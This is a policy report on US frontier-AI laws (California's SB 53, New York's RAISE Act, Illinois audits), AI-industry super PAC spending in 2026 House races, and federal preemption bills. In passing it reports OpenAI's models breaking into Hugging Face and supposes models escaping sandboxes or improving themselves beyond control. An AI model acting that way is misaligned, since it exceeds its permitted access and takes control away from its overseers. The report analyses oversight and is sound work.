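Other critics consider even this much regulation harmful. In *AI Policy Contagion*, the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, counts frontier AI laws among the "misguided mandates" spreading between states. It has warned elsewhere of "mountains of paperwork". In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that bills such as California's impose costs on the rest of the country that far outweigh their local benefits, and so risk violating the Constitution.

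The complaint about paperwork seems weak because the act requires little that large companies were not already doing. Anthropic told legislators that the act would "formalize practices" that the company and many of its competitors already followed. The constitutional argument also looks hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Several of the leading AI developers, by contrast, are based in California.

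In August 2026, a month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted the state to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve their cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would struggle to pay for them. He added that the rules might still be needed. Legislators could reduce the burden on newer companies by applying the rules only to companies above the existing $500 million threshold, though a smaller company's model could escape from a sandbox just as easily.

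Wiener defends the act as the best he could get, telling KQED in July 2026 that he had worked hard with Newsom on a bill that would make a real difference and that the governor would sign. He didn't consider the work finished. He has been harsher about those who dismissed SB 1047 as science fiction, telling Mission Local, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong." Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the House Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret it. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

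Ziosi and twelve colleagues give a more sympathetic assessment in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment. They see the act as a "critical first step" and a way to gather evidence for later and better laws. They are not neutral, since one of them, Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic. But they too want California to build up independent evaluation, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

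### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The bill was originally closer to SB 1047, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. It also gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, protected contractors who blew the whistle, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

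Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The changes kept the 72-hour deadline but lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also created an office within New York's financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect in 2027, according to Fox News.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which Senator Scott Wiener described in September as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. California had dropped that provision a year earlier. A large developer that does business in all three states will therefore have to admit auditors to comply with Illinois law, and Californians may benefit from the auditors' findings.

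Support for this type of law now extends beyond AI safety groups. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the centrist think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Its comparison includes a Massachusetts bill and a Michigan bill that a Republican introduced.

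## AI money in the 2026 House races

Three sponsors of state AI laws ran for the House in 2026. Rutinel and Wiener won. Alex Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, had far more AI money supporting him than either of them but lost a primary in Manhattan. Donors who wanted stricter AI rules helped all three. The largest network of donors who wanted lighter rules spent $8.2 million against Bores and did little to oppose the other two.

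### How independent spending works

In 2026, one person could give a House candidate at most $3,500 per election, and a company could give nothing. Donors can get around these limits by giving to a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A super PAC can run ads that praise or attack a candidate by name. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and usually must report large ad purchases within a day or two.

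Advocacy nonprofits make the money harder to trace because they can spend on politics, within limits, and mostly don't have to name their donors. When one gives to a super PAC, the filings show the nonprofit's name but not its donors. Both of the main AI networks include an advocacy nonprofit.

### The two networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025. According to Citation Needed's campaign finance tracker page *Leading the Future*, its biggest donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $50 million between them, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million. The Brockmans gave the money as individuals, though journalists often describe the network as OpenAI's. One of its super PACs, Think Big, spends on Democrats, and another, American Mission, on Republicans. The network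 spent $37.6 million on 50 races, half of it supporting Republicans.

The network announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, as reported in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed found only $75 million in the main super PAC's filings. Some of the rest probably went to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

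Leading the Future wants Congress to pass a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS, a Washington news site, calls this phrase a "euphemism for blocking states' ability to enforce AI legislation". Citation Needed also says the network aims to override stronger state rules, though a national framework could include real duties for developers.

Public First Action, a nonprofit, leads the other network, which began as a response to Leading the Future. It too has a super PAC for each party, led by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. The super PACs spent most of the network's $23.3 million across 14 races, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. The group opposes federal efforts to override state AI laws. One of the first candidates it backed was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee who had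 opposed the moratorium on such laws, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The group's organisers said it had raised more than $80 million by 30 June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The two gifts therefore made up about two-fifths of the total by late July. Most of the other donors are not public.

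In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) called for laws that would make developers test dangerous models and submit them to independent evaluation. It also wanted governments to be able to fine companies and, as a last resort, block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe. These proposals go well beyond what SB 53 requires, and further than Anthropic was willing to go in 2024, when it asked Wiener to weaken SB 1047.

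Anthropic wrote that neither gift could be used "to influence the election of any candidate". Reuters had described the February gift as money to back candidates, and so had Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Even if Public First Action keeps to Anthropic's condition, it may make little difference, because when one donor pays for public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. People at Anthropic also gave to the network's super PACs with no such condition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million, and five employees gave nearly $2.2 million between them.

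### Rutinel's two elections

In the Democratic primary on 30 June, Rutinel's main opponent was Shannon Bird, who had served with him in the Colorado House. The two agreed on nearly every issue, according to KUNC's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026). Rutinel argued that a Latino should represent the district, where about 40% of residents are Latino. He also criticised Bird for voting in committee against his 2025 bill to limit cooperation with ICE. Bird answered that the bill could have led to personal fines for state workers. She also pointed to Rutinel's past attacks on the meat and dairy industries, which are very important to the district's economy.

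AI was one of the few subjects on which Rutinel and Shannon Bird clearly disagreed. Bird opposed the 2024 Colorado AI bill that Rutinel sponsored, telling voters it went too far and would stifle innovation. But Ballotpedia's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in the Democratic primary* (2026) names immigration and agriculture as the central issues, and KUNC mentions AI only in connection with one donor.

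Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who supports AI regulation, is the only funder of a PAC called You Can Push Back. On 9 June, the PAC reported in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that it had bought $863,264.75 of television advertisements for Rutinel through a Denver firm. It spent about $977,000 on the race in total. As of July, Citation Needed listed no other AI-focused PAC in the race.

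Axios reported a much higher figure, $5.5 million from outside groups with ties to the technology industry. Most of that money came through groups that work to elect Latinos. The Latino Victory Fund and its affiliate spent $3 million, and Somos PAC spent at least $1.3 million. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy had given Somos PAC $2 million through a nonprofit. The Schmidts may have had AI in mind, but many donors support Latino candidates for other reasons. Larsen's is the only large sum clearly related to AI, and it is less than a fifth of Axios's total.

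Employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave Rutinel's campaign $265,000 directly. Bird said the district "isn't for sale", though groups that support women candidates and abortion rights had spent about $1.7 million to help her.

When the Associated Press called the primary, Rutinel was 26 points ahead. He had raised nearly twice as much as Bird and had the endorsement of Ken Salazar, the first Latino to represent Colorado in the US Senate. A million dollars of advertising probably did not decide a race with that margin.

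The general election looked much closer, and forecasters rated it a toss-up. The parties had finished less than one percentage point apart in both of the district's earlier elections, and Trump had won there by less than two points in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Incumbent Gabe Evans (R) and Manny Rutinel (D) are running* (2026). Rutinel had already dropped his support for a fracking ban, cancelling all student debt and Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance.

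On 3 November Rutinel beat Evans in a "decisive" win (Doerfler, *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win*, 2026). The Associated Press declared him the winner at 9:49 p.m. Colorado time, less than three hours after the polls closed (Associated Press, *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House*, 2026). Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress that night, and a national swing of a few points would have been enough to flip this seat regardless of the candidates' views on AI.

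Larsen's contribution looks small next to the $29.5 million that outside groups of all kinds spent on the same seat in 2024, a figure reported in Pagosa Daily Post's *Millions in Early Fundraising Flows into Colorado’s 8th District Race*.

### Wiener against another Democrat

California puts all candidates on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the November election regardless of party. On 2 June, Wiener won about 41% and Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors endorsed by Pelosi, won about 29%, according to Legis1. The best-known candidate eliminated was Saikat Chakrabarti, a progressive who had raised $5.18 million to Wiener's $3.43 million, according to figures compiled by CalMatters.

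Wiener and Chan differed on several local and national questions. Chan supported a tax on companies with highly paid chief executives and a resolution for a ceasefire in Gaza, and Wiener opposed both, as 48 Hills (2026), a local site strongly critical of Wiener, noted. They were closer on AI. Pho (2026), in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*, found that they disagreed about how to regulate it, and that their canvassers were having to learn to answer voters' questions about it. San Franciscans who wanted AI companies left alone therefore had no candidate to vote for in November.

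Chan raised more than Wiener from July to September, but Wiener kept an overall lead of $3 million, according to Gilman and Zhou's *Connie Chan ramps up fundraising, but Scott Wiener still dominant* (2026). After losing, Chakrabarti spent another $1.4 million that summer helping Chan and candidates elsewhere, according to Gazetteer SF's *Saikat Chakrabarti is still pumping money into SF’s left* (2026).

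Public First Action gave $3.5 million to Abundant Future, an outside group that backed Wiener and had spent money against Chakrabarti in the primary, according to a note in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The tracker, which is based on FEC filings, lists no direct spending by AI super PACs in Wiener's race. Most of the $3.5 million arrived late. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reported the largest payment in mid-October, about three weeks before the election.

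The $3.5 million was a large sum for this race. Wiener's own campaign had raised $5.7 million by late October, more than twice Chan's total, according to *The Astroturf Network’s Choice* by The Phoenix Project, a group that campaigns against the influence of wealthy technology donors in the city. The group welcomed polls that still showed a close contest.

Wiener won it. California counties take weeks to finish counting mail ballots, but by 10 November Pho was already calling him congressman-elect.

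### Does Anthropic's money compromise Wiener?

At a debate in October, when the $3 million had just become public, Chan questioned whether Wiener could be independent of an industry whose money was helping to elect him. Wiener replied that he had regulated AI (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*).

Chan's charge has some merit. Anthropic sells AI models, and Wiener will vote on the rules for selling them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in rules that new competitors would struggle to afford. Super PACs can't legally coordinate with a candidate, but the candidate knows who paid for the advertisements and that the same people could pay for his opponent's next time.

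Wiener's record makes it implausible that he took up AI safety to please a donor. He introduced SB 1047 two years before Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action, and he rejected about half of the changes Anthropic wanted in the bill. The donors more likely chose him because he already held these views, which is how most political giving works.

Wiener's record can't establish how he will vote in Congress. The hard cases will be those where his stated views conflict with Anthropic's interests, and his own proposals should produce some. He was alarmed by Anthropic's acceleration, as described in METR's November report, and his proposed cap on computing power would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals. If he dropped that proposal after Anthropic objected, there would be much stronger grounds for Chan's question.

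A few days before the election, Chakrabarti filed a separate complaint with the FEC, alleging that Wiener's campaign had coordinated improperly with a PAC supporting him (Gilman 2026, *Election Extra! Saikat Chakrabarti files illegal-coordination complaint about Scott Wiener PAC*). Chakrabarti was a defeated rival who was paying to help Chan, and the FEC often takes many months to resolve such complaints. If true, the allegation would be more serious than the general worry about donors, because the law permits unlimited spending only if it is independent.

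### Which side was the AI industry on?

An AI company and its staff helped to fund Wiener's supporters, and employees of four leading technology companies, including OpenAI, gave to Rutinel. Describing the two as candidates who beat the AI industry would therefore be misleading. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 and its president was funding Leading the Future, while some of its staff were giving to Rutinel, a sponsor of Colorado's AI law.

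Leading the Future, the industry's anti-regulation group, also spent little or nothing against Rutinel and Wiener. It spent $8.2 million opposing Democrats nationwide, of which $8.2 million went to opposing Bores. Allowing for rounding, it spent at most about $100,000 against all other Democrats combined.

| Candidate | Largest known sum from supporters of AI regulation | Leading the Future's spending against him | Result |
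|---|---|---|---|
| Rutinel | $977,000 from Larsen's PAC | None, or very little | Won |
| Wiener | $3.5 million from Public First Action, through Abundant Future | None, or very little | Won |
| Bores | $13.2 million from Public First Action's Democratic PAC | $8.2 million | Lost |

Observers can only guess why the network spared Wiener, the country's best-known sponsor of an AI safety law. His November opponent also wanted to regulate AI, so defeating Wiener would have gained the network little. The results of the attack on Bores may also have deterred it. The attack had made him nationally famous, and Public First Action's organisers said that the backlash against such spending brought them $20 million in ten days.

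### Bores's defeat in New York

Bores ran in the Democratic primary on 23 June for a safe seat in Manhattan, and AI was central to the campaign. Groups that favour AI regulation spent about $19 million supporting him, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, won with 39% of the vote. He had been the favourite, with $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor.

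Leading the Future gained little from Lasher's win. The network had spent $8.2 million to help defeat Bores, but Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation, and on election night he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Public First Action did no better, since its largest investment by far had gone to a candidate who lost.

Adam Kovacevich, the founder of a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future wants legislators to expect an expensive attack if they regulate AI without consulting the industry, and Public First Action wants them to expect help. Such a signal can work even when the candidate's opponent holds the same views, because other legislators may notice only that Bores lost. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that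 the signal would scare candidates away from AI safety.

### What the results can show

By one count, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries and only one had lost, while Public First Action's candidates had won every race except Bores's, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat. But both networks mostly backed incumbents, who usually win anyway, and a donor who wants to look influential has an incentive to choose candidates who are already ahead.

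The advertisements are also a weak test of voters' views on AI policies such as preemption, because they often leave those policies out. For instance, American Mission spent about $372,000 promoting a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" in an advertisement that did not explicitly mention AI, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

Of the three sponsors' races, Rutinel's primary came closest to a choice between supporting and opposing a state AI law. He won easily, so sponsoring the law evidently didn't hurt him much with Democrats in his district. It is much harder to show that it helped, because he was also the better-funded candidate and a Latino who campaigned on immigration in a heavily Latino district during a year of ICE raids. Wiener had money and name recognition from a long career in San Francisco politics. Separating the effect of AI from these other factors would require surveys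 asking voters in these districts why they chose as they did, and even those would be unreliable because people are not very good at explaining their own votes.

National polling suggests that AI was a minor issue for most people, at least in the first half of the year. In March, 57% of voters told NBC News that its risks outweighed its benefits. But in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had gained more in importance than any other. Rogelberg published that ranking in June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and public worry grew in the autumn, so AI may well have mattered more by November.

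## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Federal politicians made three main attempts to override state AI laws between May 2025 and July 2026. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws in a budget bill, but Congress rejected it. President Trump signed an executive order, but it could not cancel a state law. A Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a federal law on frontier models that would displace similar state laws, but it had not become law by December 2026.

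### The 2025 moratorium

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium to their party's main tax and spending bill in May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

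The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. The vote is poor evidence of what members thought about AI, because the bill also extended Trump's 2017 tax cuts and cut spending on Medicaid. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known the bill contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by a simple majority, but only if each provision has a real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws has almost none, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. To get a share of a new $500 million fund, states would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. The fund averaged only $10 million per state, and California could have turned its share down. But Democrats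 warned that the wording also put the existing $42 billion broadband programme at risk, and few states could have afforded to lose their share of that.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She abandoned the deal the next day and proposed removing the moratorium, which the Senate did by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters had nothing to gain by going on record for a clause that was about to lose, and Cruz himself voted for removal.

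Republican leaders considered putting a new version in the annual defence bill that autumn, but gave up in early December.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed his order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most onerous. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law for criticism, on the grounds that it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for different groups.

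The order also tried to use federal money to pressure states, as Cruz had. It directed the Commerce Department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband funds, as far as the law allowed, and directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their own grants.

An executive order directs federal agencies. It can't override state law by itself, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority only to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws. A company that breaks SB 53 therefore can't use Trump's order as a defense. The order can affect state laws only if a judge finds a law invalid, an agency uses a power that Congress has given it, or a state gives in to protect its funding.

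The task force therefore has to win in court. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, the parties agreed to pause the law before any judge had ruled on the arguments.

The funding conditions are also open to challenge. Congress can attach conditions to grants, and in 1987 the Supreme Court let it withhold some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. But Congress has to state such conditions clearly. Five months after the Senate voted down a similar condition, the order called for a new one on a programme that Congress had created in 2021.

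EPIC, the privacy group that criticised Colorado's draft rules, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents, but an agency can sometimes override state laws if Congress has given it authority over the subject. Trump's order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI that would override state ones.

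Wiener's net neutrality law survived a similar argument. After the FCC dropped its own rules, internet providers argued that federal policy blocked California's too. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2022, because the FCC had given up the authority it needed to block state rules. The FCC's authority over AI models is even less clear than its authority over internet providers.

States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. The order may have had more influence on Congress than on the states. It told White House officials to propose a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, and they published a framework in March 2026. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI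 Regulations* presents the draft that followed in June as a response to the White House.

### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would preempt state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had helped persuade her. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, supported by two more members from each party. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties".

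The draft's duties are close to those in SB 53. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework, report on new frontier models and report serious incidents. The $500 million revenue threshold and the deadlines are the same as California's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office gives a maximum fine of $1 million per day. A company that failed to publish its framework for a month could therefore owe about $30 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

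The draft would also restore the independent audits that California's legislators dropped. Every six months, a licensed auditor would check whether a large developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough.

The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts the center's current funding at $15 million a year, which the draft would allow Congress to raise to $100 million.

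Under the draft, people harmed by a catastrophe could not sue the auditor who had approved the model unless the auditor's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might agree to audit technology that could cause enormous damage. But an auditor who depends on AI companies for business and rarely has to pay for mistakes has less reason to be strict, and the risk of losing its licence would have to make up for this.

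State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules alongside the Justice Department. But if the department sued over the same violation, the audit section would pause the state's case. The state could resume its case if the federal one ended without a binding decision, but a lenient federal settlement might end both cases.

### The wording of the three-year bar

Obernolte's summary describes the preemption clause as covering state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models". *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) itself would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". A judge would apply the bill's wording, which depends less on what the state legislature intended.

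The clause would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, and so would the section on audits. Three kinds of state law would remain in force:

- general laws and common-law remedies, such as discrimination law and product liability claims
- laws on activities "upon or after" deployment, when a developer makes a model available for others to use, copy or combine with other software
- laws that support the powers the draft would give to state officials.

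Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, but "preempt" a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft itself does not make this distinction. Both kinds of state law would be unenforceable, but Congress would have replaced the federalized ones with something similar.

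### What happened to the draft

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but said that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it. According to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a House Democratic commission on AI thought the draft fell far short of what the problem required. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

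Obernolte and Trahan then turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July, the week OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face became public. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees that day and no action since. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

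The new bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would apply to large developers, defined as companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would cover a start-up that spends heavily on training but sells little, to which SB 53's main duties don't apply. Only "very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would need a licensed auditor to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Other large developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they were following their own frameworks.

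The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. None of the three state laws on frontier models gives officials a comparable power.

The preemption clause is narrower in subject but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas tied to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53. The word "new" makes its effect on SB 53 less certain than the sponsors probably intended, because California could argue that duties dating from 2026 are not new.

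### Applying the proposals to California and Colorado

No court has interpreted any of these clauses, so the table gives the most likely reading of each. "Moratorium" means the version that passed the House.

| State provision | 2025 moratorium | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: published safety framework | Blocked | Probably blocked | Probably blocked |
| SB 53: report when a model is released | Blocked | Unclear | Probably blocked |
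| SB 53: incident reports | Blocked | Unclear for released models | Probably blocked |
| SB 53: whistleblower protection | Unclear | Unclear | Probably survives |
| SB 53: public computing cluster | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| SB 26-189: notice, explanation, correction and human review | Blocked | Survives | Survives |
| SB 26-189: developer's documents for customers | Blocked | Probably survives, except perhaps on training data | Survives |
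| Colorado's general discrimination law | Survives | Survives | Survives |

SB 53 is the more exposed law because it mainly regulates developers, but the June draft might not block all of it. California requires a report when a company releases a model, and a judge could decide that this requirement falls under the draft's exception for regulating activities "upon" deployment. The sponsors clearly meant to replace these reports with federal ones, but the exception's wording doesn't clearly allow that.

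SB 53's whistleblower provisions are also hard to classify, since a rule against punishing employees is as much employment law as AI law. If the draft displaced them, some employees would lose protection. The draft protects people who report violations of federal law, while California also protects safety staff who report a serious danger that breaks no law. The draft does cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section and does not list the subject among those that states may not regulate, so California's protection would probably remain in force under that bill.

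Most of Colorado's law would remain in force because it regulates the use of automated decisions, so the rejected applicant in Denver would keep her rights under it.

Colorado's requirement that software makers give their customers documentation is more vulnerable to preemption. A developer supplies the documents when it sells the product, which suggests that the requirement falls under the exception for deployment. But the documents must describe the training data, and Trahan's office says the draft would preempt California's law on training data summaries. A software maker could argue that the two rules regulate the same thing. This argument would fail under the FRONTIER Act because Colorado's documents do not concern catastrophic risk.

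Colorado's original 2024 law would have been more vulnerable to the June draft because it required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the line between development and deployment "breaks down under scrutiny" because developers do the core safety work before anyone deploys a model. Under the draft, a state could forbid a landlord to discriminate but might not be able to require the software maker to test for bias. This is a good objection, and the FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by limiting preemption to catastrophic risk.

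### A federal minimum or a federal ceiling

Congress could write the same duties into law either as a minimum that states can exceed, like the federal minimum wage, or as a maximum that they can't.

New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a minimum standard, companies operating in New York would still have to meet the state's 72-hour deadline. If Congress also barred states from requiring faster reporting, those companies could take the full 15 days.

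Both Obernolte-Trahan proposals would set a ceiling on the subjects they preempt. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation and helps lead the Public First super PACs, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft takes the floor that state laws now provide and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Trahan's office compares the draft with the Clean Air Act, which federal and state governments enforce together. But that act also lets states set stricter limits for factories and power stations, and the draft has no equivalent provision for AI developers.

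Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, says a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Compared with SB 53, the FRONTIER Act mostly meets this test. It would add audits and emergency orders, and require companies to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its July hack under that rule.

The ceiling would limit future state laws more than existing ones. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it. It would also stop states from imposing catastrophic-risk rules on any AI developer, including those too small for the federal duties. If a small model trained on biological data turned out to be dangerous, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, a state could not require its developer to publish a safety plan. The emergency power covers only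 frontier models, so Congress would have to pass another law.

The bill would also leave a gap at the start. It sets no later date for preemption, so California would probably lose the power to enforce its framework rules as soon as the bill became law, while companies would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. Congress could easily fix this by having preemption and the federal requirement take effect on the same day.

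### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption usually start with the cost of complying with many different laws. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both proposals, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports the related argument that consistent national standards would support innovation.

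The cost argument is stronger for small companies than for the companies these bills cover. California, New York and Illinois reserve most of their duties on frontier AI for very large developers, and the three laws are similar enough for one compliance team to handle. A small firm selling hiring software has more trouble with differing state rules, but both proposals leave most of those rules in place. McGuireWoods told clients that the draft's requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI in their daily work. Preempting California's law on training data summaries would help start-ups more, because that law applies to companies of any size.

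A better argument is that a company usually trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule on training affects customers in Texas, who have no vote in California. But Colorado can regulate how a Denver landlord uses a score without changing what happens in Dallas. This is a good reason for Congress to take the lead on development and leave use to the states, roughly as Obernolte and Trahan propose. It justifies barring stricter state rules only if the federal rules are strong enough to protect the states that lose their own.

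The draft's findings also cite "international competitiveness", which in this debate mainly means competition with China. Conflicting state rules could slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones. But the existing laws on frontier models mostly require documents that the leading companies already produced, and SB 53 was already in force when METR found that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. The argument is stronger against limits on training itself, though a federal limit would slow American companies just as much as a state one.

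### The case for state laws

States can try different rules and learn from the results. The federal proposals are evidence of this, because they borrow frameworks from California and audits from Illinois. The FRONTIER Act also avoids the weakness in SB 53's reporting rules that OpenAI's hack exposed.

The experiments also have drawbacks. Colorado companies spent two years preparing for duties that the state then repealed. But Colorado could correct its law without changing the rules in other states, and it did so faster than Congress usually revises federal law.

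States have also acted when Congress has not. In December 2026, the United States still had no general federal law on the safety of frontier models, and Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity had set up only voluntary reviews. The 2025 moratorium would have left most AI-specific risks to general laws for ten years. The Obernolte-Trahan proposals are much easier to defend because they would put federal rules in place of the state laws they displace. Even the Institute for Law & AI, which thought the June draft should not pass as written, considered a version with narrower preemption a good first step.

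### Where Wiener and Rutinel stand

Wiener opposes "broad" preemption, which clearly includes the moratorium, and he called Trump's executive order outrageous. But he also wants a national standard and has suggested SB 53 as a model. The FRONTIER Act would apply most of SB 53 nationwide and add the audit requirement he failed to get in 2025, but California would lose its power to go further on the same subjects. His opposition to broad preemption doesn't show whether he would accept that trade.

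Rutinel has no clear public position on preemption. He probably would not have supported the moratorium, because it would have made the 2024 Colorado law he sponsored unenforceable. He also co-sponsored that law's replacement in 2026, after Trump had warned states against regulating AI. But Polis signed both Colorado laws and still came to favour a federal pause, so support for a state law is weak evidence that someone opposes preemption. Rutinel also has less to lose than Wiener from a deal like the FRONTIER Act, because it would leave Colorado's current law in place.

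## What Wiener and Rutinel want Congress to enact

In February 2026, Wiener thought SB 53 would make a good national rule. By December, he wanted Congress to stop companies from using AI to build ever more capable AI, and to limit the computing power they devote to research. Lotz quotes him calling self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control" and warning that Congress can't take "a year or two to figure it out".

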